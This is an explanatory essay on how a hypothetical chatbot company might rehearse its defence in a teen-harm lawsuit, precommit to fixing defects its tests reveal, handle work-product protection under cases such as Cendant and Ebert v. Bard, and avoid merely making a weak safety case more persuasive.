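### Deciding in advance what will change

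Before either rehearsal, the company writes down how it will respond to each kind of finding. A board member with no role in the lawsuit signs the list, and any later change needs a written reason.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The chatbot fails more than 1 percent of the time with any group that uses it | Change the product, and restrict its use by that group until the fix passes a new test |
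| The test leaves out people who use the chatbot | Run a new test, and stop quoting the 995 without mentioning who is missing |
| Jurors misunderstand a figure that the experts accept | Change the slide |
| Jurors believe a claim that the experts reject | Withdraw the claim |
| Jurors dislike a fact that is true and relevant | Keep the fact |

Under this list, the company has to run a new test to cover the missing teenagers, because its records show that they use the chatbot. Without the list, the team might have argued that the product was for adults and simply added "adult users" to the slide's title. The statistician and the psychiatrist design 400 conversations based on how teenagers write, and the chatbot fails 14 of them, or 3.5 percent. The true failure rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 6 percent, well above the 1 percent limit.

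The company restricts teenagers' access and changes how the chatbot responds to hints of distress. It then tests the new version on 400 fresh conversations, because it used the first set to design the fix. The chatbot fails in two of them, or 0.5 percent, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.8 percent, so the company keeps the restriction until it has done a larger test. The sales team would probably have accepted 0.5 percent, so the company should also decide before testing how certain it needs to be.

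### What the family's lawyers could obtain

*Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* ordinarily prevents a party in US federal court from demanding documents that its opponent prepared "in anticipation of litigation or for trial". Lawyers call such material work product. Molo and Margolis say this rule protects jury research, and they also have their mock jurors sign confidentiality agreements.

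The leading decision on trial consultants is *In re Cendant Corporation Securities Litigation* (Scirica, 2003). Cendant was in a legal dispute with its former auditors, Ernst & Young, and wanted to know what a consultant had told one of their witnesses. The trial judge would have allowed the questions, reasoning that the consultant's advice was "the cosmetic applied" rather than legal advice. The appeals court reversed. Scirica explained that a court can order a party to hand over ordinary work product if the opponent has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship, but that lawyers' and consultants' opinions have almost absolute protection. The jurors' raw questionnaires might therefore be easier to obtain than a consultant's advice about them. The opinion quotes an article that lists mock trials among the protected methods, though the case did not involve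 one.

The family's lawyers could still ask witnesses whether they had met a consultant and rehearsed their testimony. The lawyers could also obtain the underlying facts, including the test results and the user's conversations. In December 2026 a federal judge refused to keep ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Canada confidential, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). That dispute was about confidentiality rather than work product, but a developer should expect others to read such records.

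The expert review is harder to protect than the mock trial because it also serves the regulator's inquiry and the company's engineers. *Ebert v. C.R. Bard, Inc* (Stengel, 2014) dealt with a similar problem. Bard made a filter that doctors implant in a vein to catch blood clots. After the first claim over it, Bard's law department hired a doctor to report on the filters' safety. Stengel protected the report because Bard had commissioned it in response to lawsuits. Courts in Nevada, Ohio and Arizona had also protected it, but a California court and a federal court in Florida had not. The ChatGPT cases are in California's state courts, which have their own work-product rules.

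Bard also used the report to write a plan for fixing the problems and an evaluation of the health hazard. The plaintiff did receive those two documents, and Stengel said they offered evidence that Bard knew of problems with the earlier filter when it developed the next one. The chatbot company should likewise assume that the family will see its engineering records of the teenage test and the fix, and it can't fix the chatbot without creating such records.

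A company can also lose the protection by showing the material to an adversary, which may include a regulator that is investigating the company. Molo and Margolis sometimes share a favourable result confidentially with the other side during settlement talks, but the company should agree on the terms first.

Lawyers also cannot protect a document just by labelling it privileged. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that a judge ordered Meta to reconsider its confidentiality claims for 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

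### When the company learns of a defect

Even if the experts' report stays confidential, the company cannot ignore its findings. Once the company knows that the chatbot fails 3.5 percent of the teenage test, it will find it much harder to defend leaving the product unchanged if another teenager is harmed. One suit against OpenAI already includes a claim of failure to warn, according to Tech Observer. The company also cannot let a witness testify that it knew of no such weakness. Scirica noted that even the strongest work-product protection may give way when someone alleges false testimony.

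Whether the company must report the defect depends on the product and the country. Medical device makers must report to the FDA, and Bard entered a plea agreement in the 1990s after withholding adverse information from the agency. The US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers to report defects that could create a substantial hazard, but it was written for physical goods and may not cover a chatbot. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which might include the death but probably not a failure seen only in a test.

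Even a chatbot's legal category is in dispute. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which Focal News says would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The chatbot company should therefore ask a lawyer before the rehearsal which duties might apply, and name someone to decide, within days of a finding, whether the company must report it to a regulator or to users.

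Not inviting the experts is risky, though some lawyers might advise it because a company cannot be accused of ignoring a defect it never found. A court can still find the company negligent for failing to discover a danger that reasonable testing would have revealed, and more users could be harmed while the defect goes undetected.

### Learning to sell a weak case

One objection is that rehearsal teaches a company to be persuasive, not safe. Molo and Margolis say the purpose of jury research is to help lawyers "build a persuasive case and avoid mistakes at trial". That is a reasonable aim for a trial lawyer, but a safety case can become more persuasive without any change to the product. Changing a slide takes an afternoon, while a new test takes weeks and may produce evidence that helps the family.

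Rehearsal could leave the real decision-makers worse off. If a witness hesitates when asked how the company chose its test conversations, the jury gets a useful clue that the test may be weak. After three practice sessions, the witness may no longer hesitate, even though the test is as weak as before.

The best reply is that a rehearsal also shows the gaps to people who can fix them. In the invented case, the company heard the mock jurors' questions about teenagers while it could still run another test and protect other users. At the real trial, the jury could only have held the gap against it. METR's reviews of Anthropic only partly support this reply, because they led to better wording or reasoning more often than to new evidence.

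The objection is strongest when a company uses only lay panels. Jurors can notice that teenagers are missing, but they cannot easily tell a good test from one that a lawyer describes well. The verdict bonus also pushes the company towards selling its safety case, as does the presence of the defence lawyers, who see every reaction and can adjust their arguments. Confidentiality has the same effect if the lawyers keep the results from the engineers. The lawyers may not need to do so, since Bard shared its consultant's report with a few employees outside the law department and Stengel still protected it.

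The experts' power to demand data, the bonus for finding serious flaws, and the list of responses all work against this. The company also sets aside $200,000 for new tests before it knows whether it will need them, and nobody may change the slides until the experts have reported. The weakness is that the company could still ignore its own list. It could make that harder by giving the regulator a copy at the start.

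The company can also check which effect the rehearsal had. It can randomly show several hundred new mock jurors either the original presentation or the revised one, and ask new experts to assess both versions of the safety case without telling them which is which. If the jurors find the revised version more convincing but the experts think the evidence is no stronger, the company has mainly learned to be more persuasive.
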